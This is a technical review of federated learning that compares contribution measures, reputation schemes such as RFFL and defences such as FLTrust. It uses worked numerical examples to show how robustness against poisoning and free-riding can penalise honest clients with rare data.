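The Shapley value based on accuracy gives C twice as much as A, because the project needs C but could do without one of A and B. The cosine version gives C half as much as A, because it rewards agreement with the aggregate, and the identical updates from A and B pull the aggregate towards themselves. The problem is using similarity to the majority as the measure of value, not the approximation, which differs from the exact cosine value by less than 0.003.

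The accuracy-based Shapley value depends on the test set, so whoever chooses that set decides how much a rare class is worth. If the rare disease made up only 10% of that set, A and B would each have a Shapley value of 0.45 and C only 0.10.

The standard experiments cannot reveal this problem. When the participants differ in their classes, the number of classes each holds increases from the first participant to the last, which always holds all ten. Only the last participant can therefore be the sole source of a class, and it should also have the highest standalone accuracy, so the measure doesn't undervalue it.

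### Better measures and delayed equality

The simplest fix is to report accuracy alongside fairness. *Towards Collaborative Fairness in Federated Learning Under Imbalanced Covariate Shift* (2025) still uses the correlation with standalone accuracy, which it calls the most critical metric, but also reports the average and best accuracy. The average can still hide participants whose models would have been more accurate if they had trained alone, so reporting each participant's gain over training alone would be more informative.

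Another fix is to replace standalone accuracy with a better estimate of contribution. *Federated Learning at the Forefront of Fairness* (2026), a survey, describes a test that correlates a method's estimated contributions with the true Shapley values. The test checks whether the server assessed the participants correctly, but not whether it rewarded them accordingly. Shapley values also take a lot of computation. In Xu and colleagues' experiments with ten participants on MNIST, a method that estimated them from validation accuracy added about 141 times the training time, while the cosine method added about 5%.

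Estimating Shapley values from a sample of joining orders takes less computation but loses the exact guarantees. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Probably Approximate Shapley Fairness with Applications in Machine Learning*, found that two identical training examples can receive different estimated values. They propose guarantees that hold approximately and with high probability, and draw more samples for the values that are hardest to estimate.

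A more radical approach makes the reward temporary. In *Fair yet Asymptotically Equal Collaborative Learning* (2023), participants who contribute more have better models during training, but all models eventually converge equally well. A parameter, again called $\beta$, sets the balance between fairness and equality. The table gives results on MNIST with noisy labels. Fairness is a correlation with the loss during training, and a smaller spread in final accuracy means more equality.

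| $\beta$ | Fairness | Standard deviation of final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1/350 | 0.713 | 0.0105 |
| 1/150 | 0.678 | 0.0022 |
| 1/50 | 0.427 | 0.0036 |
| 1/20 | 0.075 | 0.0066 |

Moving from 1/350 to 1/150 cut the spread in final accuracy by about four fifths and reduced fairness only slightly. Going beyond 1/150 reduced fairness steeply without making the final accuracies any more equal. On CIFAR-10, the same first step reduced fairness from 0.555 to 0.455, a larger drop.

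Under such a scheme, the large bank would get a head start but not a lasting advantage. That may be enough if customers choose a lender early and rarely switch, or if the banks keep retraining on new data and the large bank regains its lead each time. It would not be enough for a bank that objects to its rivals ever having an equally good model.

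## Can one reputation both reward contributors and expel attackers?

CFFL measures contributions on a validation dataset, which the participants may not be able to agree on. Its successor, RFFL (Robust and Fair Federated Learning), doesn't need one. It gives each participant a single reputation, which decides how much its update counts, how much of the combined update it gets back, and whether it can stay in the project. Xu and Lyu described RFFL in *Towards Building a Robust and Fair Federated Learning System* (2020), which they revised in 2021 as *A Reputation Mechanism Is All You Need*.

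### One round of RFFL

Participants in RFFL never receive a common model. Each one keeps its own and changes it in every round.

1. Participant $i$ trains its current model on its own data and uploads its update $u_i$.
2. The server adds up the updates, using the reputations as weights: $u_N = \sum_i r_i u_i$.
3. It compares each update with this aggregate and revises the reputation, $r_i \leftarrow \alpha r_i + (1-\alpha)\cos(u_i, u_N)$. It then rescales all the reputations to add up to 1.
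4. It permanently removes anyone whose reputation is below a threshold.
5. Each remaining participant downloads the largest entries of the aggregate. Its portion is its reputation divided by the highest reputation.

The participant adds the download to its own update, after the server has subtracted the part that the participant itself supplied.

The 2020 experiments used $\alpha = 0.8$ and a threshold found by trial and error. The 2021 revision uses $\alpha = 0.95$ and a threshold of $1/(3N)$ for $N$ participants, which is a third of an equal share.

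Suppose ten honest participants always have a cosine of 0.6 with the aggregate, and two free-riders send noise with a cosine of 0. Everyone starts with a reputation of 1/12, so the threshold is 0.028. Before rescaling, the reputations add up to $0.95 + 0.05 \times 10 \times 0.6 = 1.25$. Each round therefore multiplies a free-rider's reputation by $0.95/1.25 = 0.76$.

| Round | Honest participant | Free-rider | Portion the free-rider downloads |
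|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.083 | 0.083 | – |
| 1 | 0.087 | 0.063 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.090 | 0.048 | 53% |
| 3 | 0.093 | 0.037 | 39% |
| 4 | 0.094 | 0.028 | 29% |
| 5 | 0.096 | 0.021 | Removed |

The free-rider's reputation is almost exactly at the threshold after four rounds and falls below it in the fifth. This agrees with Xu and Lyu's experiments, in which RFFL isolated free-riders within five rounds. By then, the free-rider in the example has received a good part of four aggregates, at the stage of training when models usually improve fastest.

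The rescaling causes most of the fall in a free-rider's reputation. Without it, the reputation would drop by only 5% per round and take 22 rounds to reach the threshold.

Rescaling also gives old scores less weight as the number of participants grows. With 100 honest participants at a cosine of 0.6, the reputations would add up to 3.95 before rescaling, so the old score would count for 24% instead of the nominal 95%. A newcomer with a cosine of 0 in one round would drop below a third of its starting share and be permanently removed. Xu and Lyu's attack experiments had at most 21 participants, too few for this effect to appear.

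If the cosines stay constant, each participant's reputation settles at their share of the sum of all cosines. The threshold then removes anyone whose cosine stays below a third of the average. This catches a free-rider that sends noise, but a subtler attacker could stay above the threshold. If the two free-riders were instead attackers with a cosine of 0.5, their reputations would settle at 0.071, not far below the honest participants' 0.086.

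### How much do participants gain?

Xu and Lyu report the accuracy of the best participant under RFFL and of the same participant under the other methods. The table gives their results for ten participants.

| Dataset and split | Training alone (%) | RFFL (%) | FedAvg (%) | RFFL's fairness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, equal shares | 93.4 | 93.7 | 96.8 | 83 |
| MNIST, different sizes | 94.5 | 94.5 | 96.7 | 98 |
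| MNIST, different classes | 92.8 | 92.8 | 94.5 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10, equal shares | 47.8 | 49.3 | 61.0 | 82 |
| CIFAR-10, different sizes | 52.5 | 53.0 | 64.2 | 99 |
| CIFAR-10, different classes | 44.6 | 47.2 | 49.9 | 100 |

RFFL scores very well on fairness, measured by the correlation with standalone accuracy described earlier. But the best participant gains almost nothing on MNIST and at most 2.6 points on CIFAR-10, even though that participant is entitled to the whole aggregate.

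The download rule probably explains this. When ten participants have equal reputations, each applies its own update in full and a tenth of each of the other nine. Its own update therefore carries more than half of the total weight, compared with a tenth under FedAvg. The participants' models also drift apart, so an update that suits one model may not suit another.

A high fairness score is almost automatic if every model stays close to what its owner could have trained alone. Participants who did not collaborate at all would score 100. The results for equal shares support this explanation. Those participants hold random samples of the same size, so the small differences in their standalone accuracy are mostly due to chance, yet RFFL's models reproduce these differences with a correlation of 0.83.

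FedAvg's lead over training alone is also small on MNIST, between 1.7 and 3.4 points. One reason is that the comparison uses a participant who needs little help. When participants hold different classes, for example, this participant is probably the only one with all ten digits. MNIST is also easy enough to learn from a few hundred images.

Extra local training may also explain FedAvg's odd 53% average in the 2021 revision. To compute a fairness score for FedAvg, Xu and Lyu had each participant train for one more pass over its own data at the end. If a participant had only one or two digits, its model would quickly lose accuracy on the others, and models that can classify only their owners' digits can average at most 55% in that split.

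Xu and Lyu also offer two convergence theorems. For the first, they reuse a proof for FedAvg, which they justify by noting that the reputations add up to 1, as FedAvg's weights do. But FedAvg's weights are fixed and define the loss that training minimises, while RFFL's change every round in response to the updates. By their second theorem, each participant's model converges to the server's as the learning rate shrinks to zero. If so, everyone who stays would end up with the same model, and the reward for contributing more would disappear.

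### Results by type of attack

Xu and Lyu added two attackers to ten honest participants who held equal shares of MNIST. The label flippers trained on 1s labelled as 7s. Other attackers randomised the signs of their updates, multiplied their updates by −100, or inverted random entries. The free-riders sent random numbers between −1 and 1. The table gives the honest participants' accuracy in per cent, except for label flipping, where it gives only the best participant's.

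| Attack | RFFL | FedAvg | Multi-Krum | FoolsGold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | 93.8 | 96.8 | 95.6 | 9.8 |
| Random signs | 91–94 | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| Multiplying by −100 | 92–94 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Inverting random entries | 92–94 | 9 | 17 | 8 |
| Free-riding | 91–94 | 97 | 57–64 | 10–11 |

RFFL is the only method that never fails, but FedAvg is three points more accurate under label flipping and also more accurate with free-riders present. FedAvg's model misread only 0.2% of 1s as 7s, so two label flippers are too few to matter. Free-riders also do little harm to FedAvg's accuracy, but they receive the same 97% accurate model as everyone else, while RFFL excludes them.

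The honest participants would have reached between 92% and 93% accuracy by training alone. RFFL's accuracy is the same under every attack because it is close to that level, so it cannot show whether RFFL defeated an attack or broke up the federation. The reputations are better evidence, because in the tests of the three untargeted attacks, the attackers' reputations fell clearly below the honest participants', and RFFL removed the attackers.

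The result of multiplying updates by −100 is surprising, because the algorithm published in 2020 does not limit the length of updates. Suppose the model has one parameter, ten honest participants send 1 and two attackers send −100. With equal weights, the aggregate is about −15.8. The attackers' updates have a cosine similarity of 1 with the aggregate and the honest updates have −1, so RFFL removes all ten honest participants in the second round. The opposite happened in the experiment, so the code presumably clipped or rescaled the updates first.

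Some of the baseline results are hard to believe. FedAvg and Multi-Krum had an accuracy of 10% with two attackers who randomised the signs of their updates, but about 95% with eleven such attackers. The coordinate-wise median scored 1% in several tests, far below the 10% that guessing would give, which suggests an error in the code or the reporting.

When the participants' datasets differed in size, RFFL also treated the smallest contributors inconsistently. Under three of the attacks, including free-riding, the participant with the least data reached 86% accuracy, compared with 72% when it trained alone. When the attackers inverted random entries, it reached only 73%, and the participant with the second least data got exactly its standalone accuracy of 83%. RFFL may have removed both of them along with the attackers, although Xu and Lyu do not comment on this.

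### When most participants flip labels

The most informative test had ten honest participants and eleven label flippers. FedAvg's model misclassified 48.6% of 1s as 7s. Under RFFL, the best honest participant's model misclassified no 1s as 7s, and its overall accuracy was 94.2%. Xu and Lyu present this as evidence that RFFL tolerates an attacker majority.

The 2021 revision reports the reputations in a smaller version of the experiment, with five honest participants and two, five or ten label flippers. When the flippers were the majority, the honest participants lost their reputation and RFFL removed them, which left the attackers in control of the aggregate. The attack success rate stayed at 0 because the honest participants then trained alone on clean data.

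This happens because RFFL judges updates against their own weighted average, so updates that agree with the majority are judged to be good. The reputations make the problem worse, as a small example shows. Suppose five honest participants send (1, 1) and ten flippers send (1, −1), so everyone agrees on the first parameter but the flippers push the second the wrong way.

With equal weights, the aggregate is (1, −0.33). The honest participants have a cosine of 0.45 with it, and the flippers have 0.89. The honest participants would be safe if their cosine stayed at 0.45, which is well above a third of the average. But the flippers gain reputation, so their updates count for more in the next aggregate. This moves the aggregate closer to (1, −1) and lowers the honest cosine further. With $\alpha = 0.95$ and a threshold of 1/45, RFFL removes all five honest participants in the seventh round.

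FLTrust would give the opposite result on the same fifteen updates. If clean root data gave a server update of (1, 1), the honest participants would have a trust score of 1 and the flippers 0, regardless of how many flippers there were.

Xu and Lyu avoided using a dataset on the server because it can be expensive to collect, and if it does not represent everyone, some participants will get unfairly low scores. The second problem also applies to RFFL's own reference, the aggregate. A participant whose data differ from the majority's disagrees with the aggregate, and the feedback through the weights increases the disagreement.

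### Attacking the reputation itself

Xu and Lyu's attackers ignored their own reputations. In the master's thesis *Fair and Robust Federated Learning Under Byzantines*, Azz (2024) designed attacks on the reputation mechanism and found two weaknesses. First, malicious participants can slowly shift parts of the aggregate while keeping everyone in the training, which makes everyone's model worse. This attack works better with few participants, which is a problem for a system meant for groups of banks or hospitals. Second, even simple attacks can lower honest participants' reputations until RFFL removes them.

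Azz's remedy is to add robust aggregation to RFFL. This protected RFFL against the first attack. It also improved accuracy and kept fairness good, including in tests without an attack. But rules such as the median themselves need an honest majority, so the reference would be harder to move but would still depend on the participants.

Free-riders can also do better than sending noise. *ACE* (Xu, Jia and colleagues, 2024) describes a client with poor data that predicts the next global model from recent ones and sends an update that agrees with the prediction. This takes less computation than honest training. The attack raised the client's score under five contribution measures without reducing the final model's accuracy, and none of the six countermeasures tested was adequate. RFFL might be harder to fool because participants download only part of each aggregate, but those with high reputations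 download nearly all of it. A free-rider that began by training honestly could therefore collect what it needs for the prediction.

Rewards give participants a motive to manipulate contribution scores, which an ordinary defence does not have to consider. Pejo, Biczok and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, give the example of MELLODDY, a drug-discovery project in which competing pharmaceutical companies trained models together. A company does not want to ruin a model it will use, but it might want to increase its own reward or reduce a competitor's. Pejo, Biczok and colleagues designed one attack for each purpose, and both changed the scores as intended in a range of settings. A defence that checks only for damage to the model could miss both. RFFL would also remove a competitor whose reputation fell far enough.

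A participant can also distort the model without intending an attack. *FairRFL* (Augello, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) calls clients "selfish" if they alter their training to pull the shared model towards their own data, at the expense of ordinary clients. Under RFFL, a selfish client that succeeded would also move the reference closer to its own update and so raise its reputation.

### What later systems compare clients with

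Several later systems also combine rewards or fairness with protection against bad clients. They judge clients against different references, so they differ in how far a majority can define good conduct.

Pan, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fair Graph Federated Learning via Incentive Mechanisms*, keep the cosine with the aggregate but also give credit for diverse data. Their participants hold graphs, such as molecules or social networks, and the server measures diversity by how many of the known small connection patterns occur in a participant's graphs. With plain averaging, some honest participants harmed the shared model at first and became valuable only after many rounds. These late contributors often had unusually diverse data, and the cosine alone undervalued them. The server rewards participants with model updates and a payment, which can be negative for those who do harm and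 includes compensation for late contributors.

Pan and colleagues also ran one of the few tests of RFFL by a team that didn't develop it, although they call the method CFFL. The table gives the fairness correlation on three datasets, two of molecules (PROTEINS and DD) and one of social networks (IMDB-BINARY).

| Method | PROTEINS | DD | IMDB-BINARY |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.78 |
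| Xu and Lyu's method | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Pan and colleagues' method | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.91 |

Xu and Lyu's method, RFFL, was noticeably fairer than FedAvg only on DD. On the other two datasets, the two methods scored almost the same. All three of RFFL's fairness scores were well below the values near 1 that it often reached in Xu and Lyu's own experiments. On the social networks, its participants averaged 75.2% accuracy, compared with 77.9% for training alone. Pan and colleagues adapted RFFL to graphs, which may have lowered its accuracy, and they were proposing a competing method.

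The diversity measure gives a participant with unusual data some protection from the majority. But the server computes it from summaries that participants send, and Pan and colleagues assume that everyone is honest. A dishonest participant could invent patterns. Their settings weight diversity and the cosine equally, so a participant with a cosine of −0.3 and a diversity of 0.8 would still gain value in that round.

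Bouchiha and Blanc base reputations on a filter that mixes each update with its nearest neighbours. The final simulated reputations of honest and malicious clients differed by at least 0.70, compared with about 0.68 for Multi-Krum. Both filters compare clients with one another, so a large enough group of colluders could define what counts as normal.

Another approach is to check clients against their own statements and past behaviour. *MURIM* (2025) rewards clients whose privacy settings, reported computing resources and training behaviour are consistent, and separately gives under-represented clients more influence. A majority of clients cannot easily change the result of another client's consistency check. But the PoisonedFL attack is also consistent, because it pushes in one direction throughout training, so such a check could miss it.

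Detection can also come too late to protect the rewards. In *Managing Federated Learning on Decentralized Infrastructures as a Reputation-based Collaborative Workflow* (2025), 15 of 100 participants were malicious, and their reputations grew as fast as the honest participants' until the eighth round, after which some of them dropped sharply. The malicious participants' rewards fell very low over 90 rounds, but they kept what they had already earned. Payments in money could be withheld until training ends, but participants can keep any part of a model they have already downloaded.

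Of the 2025 and 2026 systems, *GuardFed* most clearly avoids this circularity, because it scores clients against clean data on the server. Its trust score combines an update's deviation from that reference with the update's effect on fairness between groups of people. The score serves a different aim from rewarding contributors with better models, so *GuardFed* does not show that an external reference would make RFFL's rewards work.

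CFFL had already combined an external check with such rewards in 2020. An operator with a root dataset could go further and keep two scores, one to decide who stays and another to set rewards. A small but honest contributor could then receive a modest reward without risking removal.

Separate scores for rewarding contributors and expelling attackers would still affect each other. Pejo and colleagues found that switching from FedAvg to a more robust aggregation rule changed the contribution scores considerably, even when every client was honest. Krum is an extreme case because it adopts a single update. If the server used Krum and measured each contribution by how much worse the model becomes without it, nine of ten honest banks would typically score zero for that round.

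## When do these defences penalise honest clients?

An honest client with unusual data can resemble an attacker, and a defence may then give its updates less weight or exclude it. In the earlier FLTrust example, the server update was (2, 0), the honest clients A and B sent (3, 4) and (8, 6), and the attackers C and D sent (−50, 0) and (60, −80). Suppose an honest hospital E joins them. It is the only client with data on a rare disease, and it sends (0, 5).

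E's update is at a right angle to the server's, so its cosine and trust score are both 0. It gets the same weight as C, which tried to reverse the model's progress, while the attacker D keeps its score of 0.6. The aggregate stays at (1.36, 0.48), as if E had not taken part. If E had counted as much as A, the aggregate would have been (1.05, 0.83), and the second parameter, which A's and B's updates also increase, would have increased more.

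FLTrust still sends E the shared model and scores E again in the next round, whereas RFFL can permanently remove an honest client. Suppose eleven hospitals hold data on a common disease and send the update (1, 0), while a twelfth holds data on a rare disease and sends (0, 1). With the settings of the 2021 revision, the twelfth hospital's reputation falls from 0.083 to 0.025 in three rounds. That is below the threshold of 0.028, so RFFL removes it. Real hospitals' updates have more in common than these, which should make such removals slower or rarer.

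FLTrust can also penalise a client for having a lot of data, because it does not weight updates by dataset size. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) studied real medical data, including skin images from six centres. The largest centre has 9,930 training images and the smallest has 351, so if all six had equal trust scores, each image at the smallest would count 28 times as much as one at the largest.

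Malkani compared plain averaging with and without weights for dataset size, but did not test FLTrust. Ignoring size lowered average performance by 5.2 points on the skin images, 3.4 on heart disease data from four hospitals and 0.6 on breast cancer data from six regions. On the heart data, however, it raised accuracy at the worst-served hospital from 63.0% to 66.6%. Equal weights therefore reduce average performance but can protect a hospital that larger ones would otherwise outweigh.

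### Do robustness and fairness have to conflict?

Many researchers argue that a server cannot fight poisoning without harming honest minorities. The argument goes like this:

1. The server receives only the clients' updates, and in some systems their losses.
2. An honest client with rare data can send the same update or loss as a poisoner.
3. A rule that uses nothing else must then treat the two alike.
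4. A stricter filter therefore excludes more honest clients with rare data.

A rule based only on clients' messages cannot distinguish an attacker from an honest client if their messages are identical. This happens in the mimic attack described earlier, where attackers copy an honest client exactly. But a mimic can only give one client's data too much weight. *Fairis* (2026) describes a more harmful overlap, in which the attacker makes the model unfair to some groups of people while keeping its overall accuracy almost unchanged. According to *Fairis*, such updates fall within the normal range of honest ones, so a distance-based filter cannot detect them.

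The conclusion about stricter filters is less certain because it depends on which clients the filter flags. FoolsGold penalises updates that are too similar, so it is fairly unlikely to penalise an honest client with rare data but may penalise two honest hospitals with nearly identical data.

A filter can also be strict without harming honest clients if the attackers are easy to separate from them. *FedAA* (He, Chen and Zhang, 2024) keeps only a chosen percentage of clients in each round, those whose models are closest to everyone else's. On CIFAR-10 with 20% of clients malicious, keeping 80% gave both the highest accuracy (90.3%) and the smallest variation between clients. Keeping fewer made the results less even, and keeping more let attackers in. The paper presents this as a trade-off between robustness and fairness, but keeping 80% was best for both. The attackers in this test sent the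 same random number for every parameter, which makes them about as easy to separate as attackers can be.

In practice, the server rarely knows how many attackers there are. In *FUSE*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) let their filter remove four clients per round while they reduced the true number of attackers from four to zero. Accuracy hardly changed, but the filter removed honest clients in place of the missing attackers. In the worst case, the share of honest clients' fairness-weighted contribution that survived fell from 84% to 61%. An operator who overestimates the number of attackers to be safe might not notice this loss, because it doesn't show in the overall accuracy.

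### Favouring clients with high losses

The conflict is sharpest when a system deliberately favours clients that the model serves badly. Such systems aim for performance fairness, which requires the model to work about equally well for everyone. He et al. measure this by the standard deviation of performance across clients, where lower is fairer. In their test on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, FedAvg reached an accuracy of 1.9% with a reported standard deviation of 0.000, while FedAA reached 52.4% with a standard deviation of 0.006. FedAvg is fairer by this measure because its model was equally useless to everyone, so the accuracy for the worst-served client or group is more informative.

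The standard baseline for performance fairness is q-FFL (q-fair federated learning), which Tian Li and colleagues published in 2020. As Sun and colleagues define it, the server minimises $J$, which has the gradient $\nabla J$:

$$J = \frac{1}{(q+1)\,m} \sum_i F_i(w)^{q+1}, \qquad \nabla J = \frac{1}{m} \sum_i F_i(w)^{q}\, \nabla F_i(w)$$

Here $F_i(w)$ is the model's average loss on client $i$'s data and $m$ is the number of clients. With $q = 0$, this is a plain average. A larger $q$ gives more weight to clients with high losses. If the loss is 0.5 for a common client and 2 for a rare one, the rare client's gradient counts 4 times as much with $q = 1$ and 16 times as much with $q = 2$.

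q-FFL assumes that a high loss is a sign of neglect, but it can equally be a sign of false labels. If a label flipper's data contradict the model so badly that its loss is 4, its gradient counts 8 times as much as the common client's with $q = 1$ and 64 times with $q = 2$. An attacker who controls its own update doesn't even need bad data. In many systems, the client multiplies its update by $F_i^q$ before sending it, so the server cannot tell whether a long update comes from a high loss or from an attacker who scaled it up.

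Some defences filter updates by length. *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning* (Basharat, Bian and colleagues, 2025) combines q-FFL with a filter that removes a fixed number of the longest and shortest updates. H-nobs, an earlier system, removes only the longest. Sun and colleagues object that this filters on the quantity that q-FFL increases for disadvantaged clients.

In tests with ten honest clients and four attackers per round, covering seven types of attack and four datasets, H-nobs rejected between 22% and 36% of the updates from the fifth of honest clients with the highest losses. Rejecting four clients at random would have removed 29% of these updates, so on two of the datasets H-nobs rejected more of them than random selection would have. If H-nobs rejected four clients in every round, this group received between 35% and 48% of the rejections of honest clients. Under the worst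 attack for each dataset, H-nobs rejected 70% to 92% of the group's updates.

FLTrust rescales every update to the length of the server's own, which avoids the problem of scaled-up updates. But the rescaling also removes the factor $F_i^q$, whether it came from an honest client's high loss or from an attacker, and so undoes q-FFL's fairness.

### Rare data or wrong labels?

A client's loss may not show whether its data is rare or bad. *FedPCA* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) added visual noise to the images of 10% or 20% of clients to create rare data, and gave some of the other clients random wrong labels. Both kinds of client had higher losses than the rest, and their losses overlapped. On brain scans, a method designed for fairness increased the weight of both kinds, and adding a defence against wrong labels reduced the weight of both.

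The table shows how this affected accuracy on the common or rare test set, whichever the model handled worse. The affected clients had only random labels and made up 20% of clients for CIFAR-10 and 10% for the medical images. q-FedAvg is an algorithm for q-FFL, FedISM is another fairness method, and FedNoRo is a defence against wrong labels.

| Method | CIFAR-10 (%) | Brain scans (%) | Skin images (%) |
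|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 64.0 | 74.4 | 37.8 |
| q-FedAvg | 65.7 | 75.4 | 43.4 |
| q-FedAvg with the median | 63.1 | 73.0 | 38.7 |
| H-nobs, told the number of bad clients | 74.6 | 77.5 | 47.4 |
| FedISM | 69.1 | 72.9 | 37.4 |
| FedISM with FedNoRo | 76.5 | 68.8 | 29.2 |
| FedPCA, dropping suspects | 79.8 | 80.2 | 54.4 |

Adding the median cancelled most or all of q-FedAvg's gain on all three datasets, as the conflict argument predicts. The other combinations fit that argument less well. FedNoRo helped the worse-served group on CIFAR-10 but hurt it on the medical images. H-nobs, which did so badly in the tests by Sun and colleagues, beat q-FedAvg everywhere when it was given the number of clients to remove. The combinations with the median and FedNoRo were also crude, because Wu and colleagues just merged the models that each pair of methods produced. The table therefore shows that a careless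 combination can do harm, but not that robustness and fairness must compete.

FedPCA's own solution is to compare the loss with a second measure that ignores the labels. Suppose a student's answers disagree with the answer key. If the student is weak in the subject, the likely explanation is the student, but if the student is strong, the key may be wrong. FedPCA estimates how well the model can handle a client's data by how clearly its internal features separate into clusters:

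$$S_k = \log \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{C} n_{k,j}\,\lVert \bar\mu_k - \tilde\mu_{k,j} \rVert^2}{C-1}$$

Here $C$ is the number of classes, $\bar\mu_k$ is the average feature vector of client $k$'s data, and $\tilde\mu_{k,j}$ is the centre of cluster $j$, which contains $n_{k,j}$ examples. A high score means the clusters are far apart and the data are easy for the model. Rare data should have a high loss and a low score, while wrong labels should produce a loss too high for the score.

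The server sorts the clients into three groups by these two numbers and treats one group as mislabelled. It either drops that group's data or keeps only the examples that the model classifies confidently. Among the remaining clients, those with low scores get more weight, which improves performance fairness and prevents wrongful exclusion. The detector probably accounts for most of the gain. When Wu and colleagues added it to q-FedAvg, accuracy for the worse-served group on CIFAR-10 rose from 65.7% to 74.1%. FedISM with the same detector reached 81.7%, slightly more than FedPCA.

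FedPCA does not defend against a deliberate attacker, however, because clients calculate their own losses and scores. An attacker could report a high loss and a low score, as an honest client with rare data would, and FedPCA would give it more weight. On CIFAR-10, FedPCA multiplies a client's weight by $e^{-3S_k}$, so lowering the reported score $S_k$ by 1 would increase the weight about 20-fold. In addition, the published procedure always fits three groups and marks one as mislabelled, so it would apparently flag honest clients even if every label were correct.

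### Which honest clients lose influence?

Malkani's study gives the most direct evidence on whether ordinary robust rules wrongly exclude honest clients. It measures each hospital's influence on the aggregate relative to an equal share, when all hospitals are honest but the server is prepared for one attacker. An influence of 1 means an equal share, and 0 means that the hospital has no effect. The breast cancer results measure how well the model ranks patients by survival.

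| Data | Rule | Least influential hospital | Its influence | Performance | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | Median | Switzerland, the smallest of 4 | 0.49 | 72.8 | 70.9 |
| Breast cancer | Krum | South, third-largest of 6 | 0.00 | 69.0 | 82.0 |
| Skin images | Median | Centre 0, the largest of 6 | 0.48 | 44.3 | 49.6 |
| Skin images | Multi-Krum | Centre 3, fourth-largest of 6 | 0.00 | 48.0 | 49.6 |
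| Skin images | Centred clipping | Centre 0, the largest of 6 | 0.83 | 49.4 | 49.6 |

These defences can penalise large hospitals as well as small ones. The median, the trimmed mean and centred clipping all discounted whichever hospital's update was furthest from the others, and for the skin images that was the centre with more than half of the data. Multi-Krum completely excluded centre 3, although that centre had 1,807 honest training images.

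A hospital can lose influence without getting a worse model. On the heart data, the median halved Switzerland's influence, yet accuracy at the worst-served hospital rose from 66.6% to 69.8%. Wrongful exclusion and performance fairness therefore need separate measurements. The results for centred clipping also suggest that Huang and colleagues conclude too broadly that distance-based defences are unsuitable for non-IID data. These defences differ in how similar they need hospitals to be, and some do very little harm.

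*The Impact of Data Distribution on Fairness and Robustness in Federated Learning* (Ozdayi and Kantarcioglu, 2021) measured the gap in accuracy between a model's best and worst classes. It tested a defence called the robust learning rate, which counts how many clients want to increase each parameter and how many want to decrease it. If the majority is too small, the server moves the parameter the opposite way. This reverses changes that only an attacker wants, but it can also reverse changes to parameters on which honest clients disagree.

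The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 with ten clients, one of which planted a backdoor. A lower $\alpha$ means the clients' data differ more.

| $\alpha$ | Accuracy, no defence / defence (%) | Backdoor success, no defence / defence (%) | Gap between classes, no defence / defence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 75.7 / 74.1 | 89.7 / 20.2 | 35.2 / 45.5 |
| 0.5 | 74.6 / 69.4 | 90.4 / 13.3 | 32.0 / 63.1 |
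| 0.25 | 71.8 / 57.1 | 91.5 / 29.9 | 56.5 / 90.3 |

With the most varied data, the defence left a gap of 90 points between classes, so the model recognised less than a tenth of the images in at least one class. On Fashion-MNIST, the defence widened the gap from 34 to 52 points with the most varied data but made little difference otherwise. These figures compare classes rather than clients, but a client whose data came mostly from the worst class would get poor results.

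Salazar, Araujo and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning*, define group fairness as equitable outcomes for groups of people, such as men and women, and point out that one client may hold data from several groups. A server could therefore treat all hospitals well and still fail the same minority in each. Malkani reports that Touat and Bouchenak observed unfairness between demographic groups when they used robust aggregation on tabular data. *Can Private Machine Learning Be Fair?* (2025) also reports that three robust training methods can introduce unfairness.

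There seem to be few direct measurements of how often FLTrust or RFFL wrongly excludes honest clients. Sun and colleagues included FLTrust in their accuracy tests, but not in their count of rejected clients. Under the attack that hurt it most on CIFAR-10, FLTrust's accuracy was 43.8% overall and 30.5% for the tenth of clients with the lowest accuracy. It is unclear from these figures whether FLTrust had excluded those clients or had failed to stop the attack. Perifanis and Pavlidis recorded trust scores and found that no honest client scored zero, but their root data covered every class and came from the same source as the clients' sketches. None of these studies counted how many honest clients FLTrust rejects when their class or user group is missing from the root dataset.

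### When is exclusion worth the cost?

When a defence excludes an honest client, the other clients lose the benefit of its data. Malkani measured this loss by training without each hospital in turn. On the heart data, an unweighted average lost 8.2 points of accuracy without Cleveland, the largest hospital. When Cleveland stayed in and attacked, accuracy fell by 15.4 points, of which 8.2 came from losing its honest data and 7.2 from the attack itself.

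Excluding Cleveland always lowers performance by 8.2 points, while keeping it lowers performance by 15.4 points if it is malicious and not at all if it is honest. Exclusion is therefore worthwhile only if Cleveland's probability of being malicious is above 8.2/15.4, or about 53%. For Northeast, the largest region in the breast cancer data, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 17%, because its attacks did more damage and excluding its data did less.

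Once the server uses a robust rule, expelling a suspect may bring no further benefit. With the median, Cleveland's attacks did no more damage than its absence, so excluding it gained nothing even if it was malicious. If it was honest, excluding it lost 19.1 points. The attacks in this test were moderate, and exclusion would be far more useful against a client that sends a huge update to an undefended average. But in a federation of four hospitals, a permanent ban like RFFL's needs much better evidence than a few low scores.

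The calculation also leaves out the excluded hospital's own patients. When Malkani trained without Hungary, accuracy on Hungary's patients fell by up to 34.4 points, depending on the rule. For one of the skin centres, the largest fall was 42.0 points.

### A reference for each class

The first step of the conflict argument assumes that the server has only the clients' messages, so it can fail when the server also has an external reference. Suppose the root dataset in the opening example had included some cases of E's rare disease, and the server update had been (2, 1) instead of (2, 0).

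| Client | Trust score with (2, 0) | Trust score with (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| A (honest) | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| B (honest) | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| C (attacker) | 0 | 0 |
| D (attacker) | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| E (honest, rare disease) | 0 | 0.45 |

E now scores higher than D. An attacker who knew the new server update could choose a better direction than D's, but that would not change E's score. A client's history is less useful here, because a hospital that specialises in a rare disease will send unusual updates in every round.

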